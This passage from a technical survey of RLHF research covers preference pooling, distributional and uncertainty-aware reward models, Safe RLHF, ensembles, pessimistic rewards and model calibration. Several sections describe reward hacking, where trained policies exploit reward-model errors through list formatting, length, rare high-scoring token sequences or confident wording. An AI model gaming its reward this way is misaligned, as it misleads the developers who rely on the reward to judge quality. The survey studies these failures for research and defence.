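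Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much value this pooling can cost. They put each user's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and let a number, here called k, measure how sharply votes respond to differences in value. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee more than a fraction

2(1 − e⁻ᵏ)/(k(1 + e⁻ᵏ))

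of the best possible average value. For k = 5 this is 39%. The proof balances a small group with a lot to gain against a large group with little. For instance, 1% of users might value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 99% value that response at 0 and all others at 0.004. Every comparison then splits evenly, so nothing in the votes shows that the first response is worth 2.5 times as much on average as any other.

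Standard RLHF can fall further short, and under a limit on KL divergence its worst-case shortfall grows exponentially with k. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee by training a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against any other policy close to the starting model. These results describe worst cases and don't estimate the shortfall for real users.

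How consistently people choose one response over another is also a poor guide to how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would choose a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry formula gives both improvements the same size. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so they can't be used to measure how often people prefer one response to the other.

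### Disagreement, inconsistency and ignorance

A split vote can have several causes, which a single score does not separate. Users may want different things, each user may be inconsistent, or many may see no difference and choose only because they have to. The developer may also have too few votes to estimate the lead precisely. Seven votes out of ten and 7,000 out of 10,000 both put A ahead by 0.85 in log-odds, but the standard error of that lead is 0.69 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

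If the model must reply without asking the user a question, it should be equally cautious about a 30% chance that this user loses 5, whether that chance reflects a divided population or doubt about one person. The reason for the uncertainty matters when deciding what to do next, because collecting more votes helps when there are too few, while asking the user helps when people want different things.

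Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish between a population that chooses at random, one divided into two firm camps, and one in which nobody has a preference. All three can produce an even split. Researchers can tell them apart by asking annotators the same question twice and allowing them to abstain. Repeated questions reveal firm camps because one person's two answers agree more often than answers from two different people. Abstentions show how many annotators have no preference.

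In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues tested a rule for choosing whether to average out noise, personalise the response or ask the user. The rule did little better than chance with anonymous votes alone, but it reliably chose correctly with both additions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that most annotators in the PluriHarms dataset were more consistent than chance, but to widely varying degrees, so real annotators don't divide neatly into consistent and inconsistent ones.

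*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording who disagrees with whom and on which items. These records would show that 30% of users firmly reject A, but not that they lose 5.

### Reward models that output a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a distribution of possible values instead of one score. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed list of values. Both learn from ordinary comparisons. In the first version,

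P(A preferred) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)).

The spread is meant to capture hidden context, not the reward model's ignorance from limited data, which would remain a separate problem.

The researchers tested the idea on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward models' input did not include which instruction applied. The researchers then had the models score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, and counted how often the harmful response scored higher. They also measured how often each model's scores matched annotators' judgments of which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

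| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response scores higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of values, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
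| List of values, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributions reflected the conflict between the two instructions. In the mean-and-spread version, the responses explained 0.89 of the variation in value for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined. When responses were ranked by their mean values, both distributional models favoured harmful responses more often than the single-score model did. The improvement came from ranking responses by the 1st percentile, which is near the bottom of the model's predicted range. The test covers only the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them.

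In the running example, ranking by the 1st percentile would select B whether the minority lost 5 or only 0.1. If B is worth exactly 0, A's 1st percentile is above 0 only when more than 99% of users prefer A, so the rule acts as a confidence threshold of 0.99, which corresponds to a fixed penalty of 99. The learned means don't reflect the stakes either. In the mean-and-spread version, any fit that reproduces a 70% vote for A gives A a higher mean than B, although A's true average is 0.8 lower.

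Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that comparisons also don't determine the scale of the distributions, because doubling every mean and standard deviation changes none of the predicted votes. They solve this by adding two labels to each response, which record whether its quality passes a low threshold and a high one. If a response has an 84% chance of passing a threshold of 0 and a 50% chance of passing a threshold of 1, its mean and standard deviation are both about 1. Fang and colleagues report that their method improved both reward models and the policies trained on them on four datasets with divided annotators. But losses of 5 and 500 could both fall below the lower threshold and get the same labels. The researchers also derived their labels from other reward models or language-model judges, whose outputs may not have reflected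 the stakes either.

A bell curve also fits poorly when users form two camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model whose distributions can have several peaks, and more often do where human raters disagree more. Better descriptions of these cases would be useful, because *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that the ratings of reward models and language-model judges tracked human ratings much less closely where annotators disagreed.

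*DARC* (2026), a method for choosing cautiously among candidate responses, can combine several reward models. It first rescales each model's scores to the same average and spread on every prompt. This makes the models' scores comparable, but a prompt where the responses differ by 5 points then looks the same as one where they differ by 0.05.

### Asking how much better

A developer can also ask annotators how strongly they prefer a response. Whitfill and Slocum had five annotators state how much they would pay to replace one response with another, across more than 25,000 pairs. This took about 6–10% longer than choosing between the responses. The researchers fit the difference in scores to these amounts by least squares, so the fitted difference is the average amount stated. If the users in the running example reported their stakes accurately, A would score 0.8 below B. With β = 0.1, the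 optimal policy would choose B about 3,000 times as often as A.

In one experiment, annotators judged two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on payments selected the model the annotator preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In a full training run, using payments changed which comparisons the model got right more than how many. The payment-trained model favoured the preferred response in 51.6% of pairs, and the DPO model did so in 51.1%. When the researchers weighted each pair by its payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on differences of style.

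The payments were hypothetical, and they measure need imperfectly. A low-income student might offer less for information about the Pell Grant than a rich student would offer for a better-written essay. Whitfill and Slocum also suggest dividing each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts to make them comparable across annotators. This would shrink the amounts of an annotator whose stakes really are higher in every comparison.

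The benefit of strength labels depends on how training uses them. A margin loss asks the preferred response to lead by some amount m, so each vote contributes

ln(1 + exp(m − lead)).

With margins equal to the true stakes in the example, A's lead rises from 0.85 to 1.29. Each vote has a limited effect on the gap between the scores, so the minority's larger margin can't make up for its smaller numbers. Weighting each vote by its stake instead, with no margin, changes A's lead to ln(0.7/1.5) = −0.76, which puts B ahead. Whitfill and Slocum note that two earlier methods, REBEL and DPO with an offset, take their preference strengths from a reward model fitted to ordinary comparisons, which has already lost the information about stakes.

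### A separate model for harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) have annotators label a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, then rank pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model, which gives unsafe responses a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. Zero has no such meaning in an ordinary reward model, since only differences between its scores matter.

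Training then maximises reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. The weight on cost rises when the average is above the limit and falls when it is below. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, but none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable weight did. Three rounds of the full method reduced the share of harmful responses on their test prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges rated the final model more helpful than the original.

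The cost model still reflects severity only indirectly. Its safety labels have two values, so if it were trained on them alone, the cost would reflect how likely annotators are to call a response unsafe, not how much harm the response does. If 30% of annotators labelled A unsafe, its cost would be −0.85, on the safe side of zero. The limit also applies to the average cost, so nine responses with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 9.

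Later methods tighten Safe RLHF's limit on cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for giving no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to stay within that limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor that adds such a guarantee and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The 2026 paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates a response.

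### Annotators and rubrics that account for harm to others

Annotators can consider harm to others when they vote. In the running example, B would win most of the votes if more than two in seven of the people who gain from A knew about the harm to others and voted for B because of it. A developer could ask annotators to vote this way, but the evidence from Safe RLHF suggests that weighing help against harm in a single vote is difficult. When Dai and colleagues asked for one overall preference, annotators agreed 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety judged separately. The share of labels that passed the researchers' checks fell from at least 90% to below 80%. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF.

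Annotators who consider other people's interests when they vote can change which response wins on a prompt, but their votes still don't record how much better that response is. Whitfill and Slocum's proof concerns a single consistent set of preferences, so it applies even if every annotator weighs everyone's interests correctly.

Developers can also replace votes with a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. A rubric might give 1 point for answering the question and deduct 5 for dangerous advice, and a person or a model would check each response against it. The reward then includes the penalty at the size the developer chose, but the rubric doesn't penalize harms missing from the list. The grader also has to weight each deduction by its probability. If there is a 30% chance that the advice is dangerous, the expected deduction is 1.5 points, which outweighs the point for answering.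 A grader who applies the deduction only when danger is more likely than not would give the response full marks.

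## Whether reward models know where they are wrong

Even when a rubric sets the right penalties, the reward model that applies it has to score responses unlike any in its training data. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models independently on the same preference data with the same settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to the same answer about who created Superman. The models differed only because of randomness in training, yet training a policy against any one of them would use its scores as if they were exact. If developers could estimate how far off each score is likely to be, they could make the policy more careful where the reward model is unreliable.

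### Estimating the uncertainty of a score

One way to estimate how reliable a score is uses an ensemble, a group of reward models trained for the same task from different random starting values or on different samples of the comparisons. Developers treat the average score for a response as reliable if the members' scores are similar, and as doubtful if they vary. Training several full models takes a lot of compute, so some ensembles share most of one network. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a different way of combining reward models, mentions ensembles whose members differ only in a final linear layer and ensembles whose members each have their own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. It cites a comparison in which the adapters did more to prevent reward hacking, where a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors.

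The members' scores also need a common zero point, which Bradley–Terry training does not provide. Suppose one member scores two responses 2 and 1, and another scores them 0 and 1.5. The responses' lowest scores are 0 and 1, so a cautious rule that compares lowest scores picks the second response. Adding 5 to both the second member's scores changes none of its predicted votes, but the lowest scores become 2 and 1, and the rule picks the first response. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solved this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

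A Bayesian last layer needs only one network. The network turns a prompt and response into a list of features φ, and the final layer multiplies them by weights to get the reward. If the weights are uncertain, with mean w and covariance matrix Σ, the reward has

mean w·φ and variance φᵀΣφ.

A response with an unusual combination of features gets a large variance, because the training comparisons determine the weights well only for the combinations they contain. The method can still miss an unfamiliar kind of bad response if the earlier layers give it familiar features.

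Developers can also ask a model for its uncertainty directly. Banerjee and colleagues asked Gemini and DeepSeek models for a lower score a and an upper score b, and measured uncertainty as (b − a)²/12, the variance of a score that is equally likely to fall anywhere between them. A range of 40 to 70 gives a variance of 75. However, their prompt asked for a wide range where people would disagree. A model could predict with confidence that a poem will divide readers and still give a wide range. The ranges therefore measure something closer to disagreement between users, which distributional reward models represent, than to the chance of a scoring error.

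### How well disagreement predicts error

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested ensembles on summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned several copies of one pretrained network, each with a new final layer and a random half of the comparisons. To measure errors exactly, they trained a separate reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained the ensembles on a smaller set of votes sampled from those predictions.

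Disagreement among the ensemble's members only weakly predicted the ensemble's errors. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, which accounts for 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving also used disagreement to select 4,096 comparisons for training, on the theory that labels are most useful where members disagree. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

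The predicted vote shares were nevertheless well calibrated, even on summaries of news articles, which the training data did not include. The largest reward model was also about as accurate on news, agreeing with human labels on 65.9% of the news comparisons and 64.8% of the Reddit comparisons. A reward model can therefore predict votes with the right confidence on average and still give little indication of where it is wrong. A predicted 60–40 split may reflect either divided users or the model's uncertainty about what they prefer.

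Moving from Reddit posts to news articles is also a mild test, because nobody had selected the news summaries for high scores. Policy training does select for high scores, including mistaken ones, and Eisenstein and colleagues studied the effects of that selection. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times to get 25 reward models for each task and size.

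On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest reward models were right 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as a policy trained against one of them, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more, and they overrated each other's top choices. These results support Gleave and Irving's earlier suspicion that their ensemble performed poorly because its members all came from one pretrained network.

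Labels that don't record the annotator's confidence may also limit calibration. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vote looks the same in the data whether the annotator was 51% or 99% sure. It recommends recording that confidence and training on it with a measure such as the Brier score. Gleave and Irving's results suggest that ordinary votes can be enough to calibrate the predicted shares over many comparisons. Stated confidence would add information about each comparison, where a single vote provides little.

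### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

An ensemble does not reveal a mistake that all its members make. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat model against five separately pretrained reward models. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists, but after training, about half of the policy's answers were. Summaries from policies trained for quality doubled in length, while those from policies trained for factual accuracy became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Averaging the five scores prevented none of these changes because all five models scored them as improvements.

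Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by arguing that the uncertainty estimates work near the reward models' training examples but can fail far from them. Ensemble members tend to disagree about close calls that resemble those examples. Farther away, where policy training moves the responses, the members may all extend the same pattern, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and agree with high confidence.

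Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive how much the members' agreement reveals. Suppose J judges, which may be reward models or language models that grade responses, make errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. If the judges have no constant differences in their scoring of a prompt, then

variance of the average error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

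and

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores around their average. For four judges with uncorrelated errors, the average error has a variance of 0.25σ² and the expected disagreement is 0.75σ². If the correlation is 0.9, the values are 0.925σ² and 0.075σ². The second panel agrees much more, and its average is much less reliable.

No calculation on the scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates confident-sounding answers by 1 point, the scores are the same as if the judges were accurate and those answers really were 1 point better. Afrin and Shihab prove the general version of this argument. To detect a shared error, a developer therefore needs outside evidence of quality.

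Adding judges helps less than it would if they were independent. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges reduced the variance of the error only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would have. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would reduce the variance only as much as 1.8 independent ones.

The outside evidence can be unreliable too. Researchers often measure true quality with a larger reward model or another judge left out of the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab compared two such judges from different model families. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so a training method could look successful there according to one judge and harmful according to the other. Eisenstein and colleagues found a milder version of this problem, in which an evaluator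 that had not learned from the same preference data as their reward models detected more reward hacking than one that had.

### What an optimiser does with the variance

Policy training aims to maximize average reward, so only the mean of an uncertain reward matters. If a developer trains on the mean score of an ensemble of reward models, a response that every model scores 2 gets the same reward as one whose scores of −3 and 7 average to 2. The developer has to change the reward for this variance to affect training.

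Hahami and colleagues derive one way to do so from an imaginary opponent. The reward model supplies a distribution of possible rewards for a response. The opponent can replace it with a worse distribution but must pay η times the KL divergence between the two. The response's effective reward is the lowest total of average reward and payment that the opponent can reach, which works out as

−η ln E[exp(−r/η)],

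where E is the average over the reward model's distribution of the reward r. For a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², the average of exp(−r/η) is exp(−m/η + s²/(2η²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −η gives

m − s²/(2η).

The opponent's best move is to lower the mean by s²/η. It incurs a penalty of half that amount, so the effective reward falls by the other half, s²/(2η). A smaller η reduces the penalty for a given shift and so makes the effective reward more cautious.

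Reversing both signs in the general formula gives an optimistic reward, η ln E[exp(r/η)], which is m + s²/(2η) for a normal distribution. This version arises from the optimal KL-regularised policy, which multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β). If we average that factor over the possible rewards, a reward above the mean raises the average more than one equally far below the mean lowers it, so the policy favours responses whose rewards are uncertain.

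Suppose one response has m = 2 and s = 1, and another has m = 1.8 and s = 0.2. With η = 1, the effective rewards are as follows.

| Rule | m = 2, s = 1 | m = 1.8, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| Optimistic | 2.50 | 1.82 |
| Pessimistic | 1.50 | 1.78 |

The pessimistic rule reverses the ranking. It does so whenever η is below 2.4, and above that value the first response keeps its lead.

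Hahami and colleagues set η equal to the KL weight β so that developers don't have to tune it separately. They acknowledge that the two serve different purposes, since β limits how far the policy moves from its starting model and η expresses how little the developer trusts the reward model. Linking them makes the reward most pessimistic when the KL penalty is weakest and the policy is therefore freest to exploit the reward model's errors.

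The derivation covers three rules that Thomas Coste and colleagues introduced for ensembles in 2023. The effective reward approaches the members' mean score as η grows and their lowest score as η shrinks. The third rule, the mean minus a multiple of the variance, is exact for normal distributions when the multiple is 1/(2η).

The variance rule can fail badly for other distributions. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the estimated variance is 1.6.

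| η | Exact pessimistic reward | Mean minus variance/(2η) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −6.60 |

With η = 0.1, the variance rule gives the response a reward far below the lowest score from any ensemble member. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule as the default, because one can learn little from a small ensemble about the shape of the distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance is hard to estimate. With five members and normally distributed scores, its standard error is about 71% of the true variance, so equally uncertain responses can receive very different deductions.

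### How much ensembles and pessimism help

Over-optimisation happens when a policy's reward keeps rising while the quality of its responses stops improving or falls. Coste and colleagues reported that combining scores pessimistically across an ensemble of reward models reduced over-optimisation, but their preference labels were synthetic. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and reached more negative conclusions.

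One of their tests used best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes several responses and the reward model selects one. For Reddit summaries and the largest reward models, they used a still larger reward model to compare the selected summary with one from the starting model. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the average of five from one pretraining run, and 90% with the average of five from different runs. Using the lowest score did worse than the alternatives overall. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean helped slightly with the smaller reward models, but the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging varied reward models rather than from extra caution where they disagreed.

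Full RLHF moved the policy further from its starting model and produced clearer over-optimisation. The evaluator's reward eventually fell most often with single reward models, and in many cases with ensembles from one pretraining run. It fell least often with ensembles from different pretraining runs, and then only with the smallest reward models.

Banerjee and colleagues instead multiplied the penalty for moving away from the starting model by the variance of the reward, so the policy changes less on responses with unreliable scores. They trained 80 small GPT-2 policies this way, using ten reward models, and another 80 with the ordinary method. They used a larger reward model as the measure of true reward. By that measure, 29% of the policies trained with the ordinary method scored below the starting model, compared with 5% of those trained with theirs. The average reward was 0.31 with the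 ordinary method and 0.34 with theirs, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In six further pairings of larger policies with language-model judges, the same risk fell by 5 to 29 percentage points. These tests are less informative about mistaken reward models. The training reward was a random number from the judge's stated range, and the true reward was the midpoint of that range. The errors were therefore random and averaged zero, whereas the preference for lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment pushed every policy in the same direction.

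Pessimism is also possible without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents PEPO, a method that splits the preference data into equal parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. PEPO then combines the policies by taking, for each response, the lowest probability any of them assigns it, after adjusting for scale, so a response remains likely only if every policy assigns it a reasonably high probability.

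Barla and colleagues compared the trained models with their starting models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of instructions for testing chatbots. Ordinary DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. PEPO also did better than two existing methods for limiting over-optimisation, even with each method measured at its best epoch.

| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
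|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Using more policies did not always help, because each one then learned from less data. Three policies were enough to stop the decline for Llama, and two were enough for the 7-billion-parameter models. In two of the smaller models, the win rate fell when Barla and colleagues added more policies.

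The exact version of PEPO draws a response from one policy and is less likely to accept it when the other policies assign it a lower probability. If no response is likely under all the policies, it keeps rejecting draws. Barla and colleagues suggest that the model could reply "I do not know" after a set number of rejections, but leave this for future work. Such a model would abstain when its training data were inconclusive. But the limit on draws would be the same for a trivia question and a question about medication, unless the developer tied it to how serious an error would be.

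In Afrin and Shihab's comparison of six ways to combine judges, the pessimistic rules had little effect. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems, and at least one answer was correct for 44 of them. The plain mean of five judges selected a correct answer for 12 problems. The lowest-score rule and a rule that penalised uncertainty each selected 13, and the best single judge selected 9. A difference of one problem could easily be due to chance, and the model got only 3% of its answers right, which is a weak basis for general conclusions. Averaging five judges did overstate the quality of the selected answer less than using a single judge.

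### Errors too large for a KL penalty

Developers also rely on the KL penalty to limit reward hacking, since a policy that stays close to its starting model should mostly write responses that the reward model can judge. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this protection can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows.

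Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates one of the starting model's responses by more than t is 1/t². A policy could raise the frequency of those overrated responses to 10/t and otherwise change nothing, which would raise its average reward by at least 10. For t = 10,000, the policy uses them in one reply out of 1,000, and its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.01. For t = 1,000,000, the divergence is about 0.00015. A policy can therefore gain any amount of reward with almost no KL divergence, while nearly all its replies stay the same and its true quality hardly changes.

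If the chance of an error above t were instead exp(−t), such responses would be so rare that making them this common would require a divergence of about 10. With β = 1, the penalty would cancel the gain. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty eventually produces policies of arbitrarily high quality if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality itself is light-tailed and unbounded. They add that real errors probably aren't independent of quality.

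The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed safe from the extreme case. They had Starling 7B, an open reward model, score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of replies would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. A more powerful search might find sequences with even higher scores, and the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about the errors. The theorem also shows only that bad policies with high reward exist, and training may never reach them.

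A developer can rule out the extreme case by capping the reward, but this can hide real differences in stakes as well as remove errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true profits are heavy-tailed. If its reward is confined to a fixed range, the reward stays the same however far a gain or loss goes beyond that range. For a chatbot, a lower limit of −5 would make a harm of −500 count the same as a harm of −5, and the policy would take risks that it would avoid under the uncapped reward.

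### Caution about uncertainty and caution about costs

Pessimism lowers the reward of an uncertain response even if the possible error is in the user's favour. Expected gain lowers it only to the extent that possible losses outweigh possible gains. The table shows three responses under both approaches, with η = 1 for the pessimistic rules.

| Response | Possible values | Expected gain | Mean minus variance/2 | Exact pessimistic reward |
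|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Possible bonus | 1 (90%) or 11 (10%) | 2 | −2.5 | 1.11 |
| Possible harm | 3 (90%) or −7 (10%) | 2 | −2.5 | −4.70 |

The possible bonus is never worse than the safe response, yet the variance rule rejects it as firmly as the possible harm. The exact rule depends mainly on low values, so it accepts the bonus. But it still rejects the possible harm, which an agent maximising expected gain would accept because the average is 2. If the bad outcome were −27 instead of −7, the expected gain would be 0, and that agent would choose the safe response too. Its choice depends on the size and probability of the loss, so it can change when an error becomes more harmful, even if the agent's uncertainty stays the same.

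The difference also affects when a model should abstain. Under expected gain, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.75 for a penalty of 3. If the developer subtracts half the variance from the reward, the thresholds rise to 0.71 and 0.91. With a penalty of 1, a wrong answer loses only as much as a right one gains, but a model following the second rule would still decline to answer at 60% confidence. A tester could mistake this for hedging against errors that are penalized more heavily. The threshold rises with the penalty under either rule, so the tester has to check both where the model starts to answer and whether that point moves.

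Expected gain can also justify some distrust of high scores, as with the bold action in the earlier discussion of Goodhart's law. Suppose true rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores in the first table of effective rewards are true rewards plus normally distributed errors. The score of 2 with an error of 1 then implies an expected reward of 1.00, and the score of 1.8 with an error of 0.2 implies 1.73. This correction reverses the ranking, just as pessimism does. But the correction raises low scores, while pessimism lowers them further. A score of −2 with an error of 1 implies an expected reward of −1, because part of the low score is probably bad luck, while pessimism lowers it to −2.5. Policy training mostly favors responses with high scores, so pessimism can be a useful substitute for the correction at high scores, even though it is wrong at low ones.

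Neither adjustment recovers information about stakes that the preference data left out. In the earlier example, response A wins the vote because it suits 70% of users, although it seriously harms the other 30%. After ten votes, a pessimistic rule with η = 1 reduces A's lead from 0.85 to 0.61, but after 10,000 votes it barely reduces the lead. The reward model's low uncertainty about how people vote is then justified, but it still scores A higher, even though A has the lower expected gain.

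## How well trained models estimate their own uncertainty

After training, a language model no longer has a reward model to score its answers, so how well it hedges depends on how accurately it evaluates them itself. Researchers estimate a model's confidence in several ways, and these methods often give different results.

### Three measures of confidence

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of the answer letters and treat the highest as the model's confidence. Open-ended answers are harder to measure this way because the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model asked for the capital of France may give nearly all its probability to the right answer but split it between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

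Verbal confidence is how sure a model says it is when asked. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models pick one of ten labelled levels or give a number from 0 to 100. Researchers can use this method even when a developer keeps the token probabilities private. But the model's reply is generated text, so training that changes how a model talks can change its verbal confidence without changing the accuracy of its answers.

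The third approach uses evidence from outside a single answer. Researchers can ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal activations whether an answer is right. Agreement measures only consistency, and a model that has learned a wrong date may repeat it every time. Training a probe requires access to these activations and a set of questions with known answers.

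These measures can differ widely in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to B in six runs out of ten and to C in the other four. Because the reasoning has already determined the answer, the model may give its chosen letter a probability of 99% in every run, even though only 60% of the runs agree on B.

### Calibration before and after preference training

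In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Calibration plots in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model was less well calibrated after post-training than before. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Katherine Tian and colleagues found that the stated confidence of RLHF models was often better calibrated than their token probabilities.

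Pretraining encourages accurate probabilities because the loss depends on the probability the model gave the token that came next. Training for reward has no such effect. Suppose a starting model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and these are the true chances that each is right. If raters choose A 55% of the time, the reward model scores A 0.2 higher than B. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 92%, although A is right only 60% of the time.

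This kind of sharpening raises confidence but can leave the order of the answers unchanged. In that case, researchers can correct much of it with temperature scaling, which divides the log-probabilities by a constant fitted on separate questions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, fitted a constant of 4.1 for GPT-4o. On a question with two options, dividing by 4.1 would turn a probability of 98% into 72%.

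The evidence on verbal confidence is more mixed. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked two pairs of open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Each pair had one model from before preference training and one from after. The preference-trained models gave mostly high scores, while the others gave a wider range. Leng and colleagues also trained models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and write that it made calibration worse. But for Llama 3 8B, calibration error fell in nine of 12 comparisons across six datasets and two kinds of prompt. For Mistral 7B, most changes in calibration error were smaller than 0.02.

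Calibration error can fall simply because a model's answers improve. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning rose from 54.8% to 73.9% after training, and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about 98.5% before training and 99.6% after, so the error fell because accuracy rose.

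### How preferences can reward confident wording

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces models' overconfidence to annotators' choices. In four public preference datasets, annotators chose responses with hedges such as "I think" 9% less often than plain statements. They also preferred plain statements to emphatic ones with phrases such as "I'm certain". The bias against hedges alone is enough to make a model sound more confident, because readers take plain statements as confident ones. In a trivia game, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

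An open reward model trained on such data gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged statements would mean that raters prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time, a far stronger preference than the annotators showed. The test responses were only opening phrases such as "I think it's", with no answer, so the scores may not carry over to full responses. In the GPT-3 family, the pretrained and fine-tuned models used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and the RLHF model did the reverse.

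*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on complete answers, and all of them preferred a wrong answer stated directly to a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A policy trained against such a reward model would lose reward for admitting doubt even when its answer was wrong.

Leng and colleagues found a similar bias towards high numbers. They took two copies of the same response and attached a random confidence score to each, between 7 and 10 for one copy and between 0 and 3 for the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the response was good or bad.

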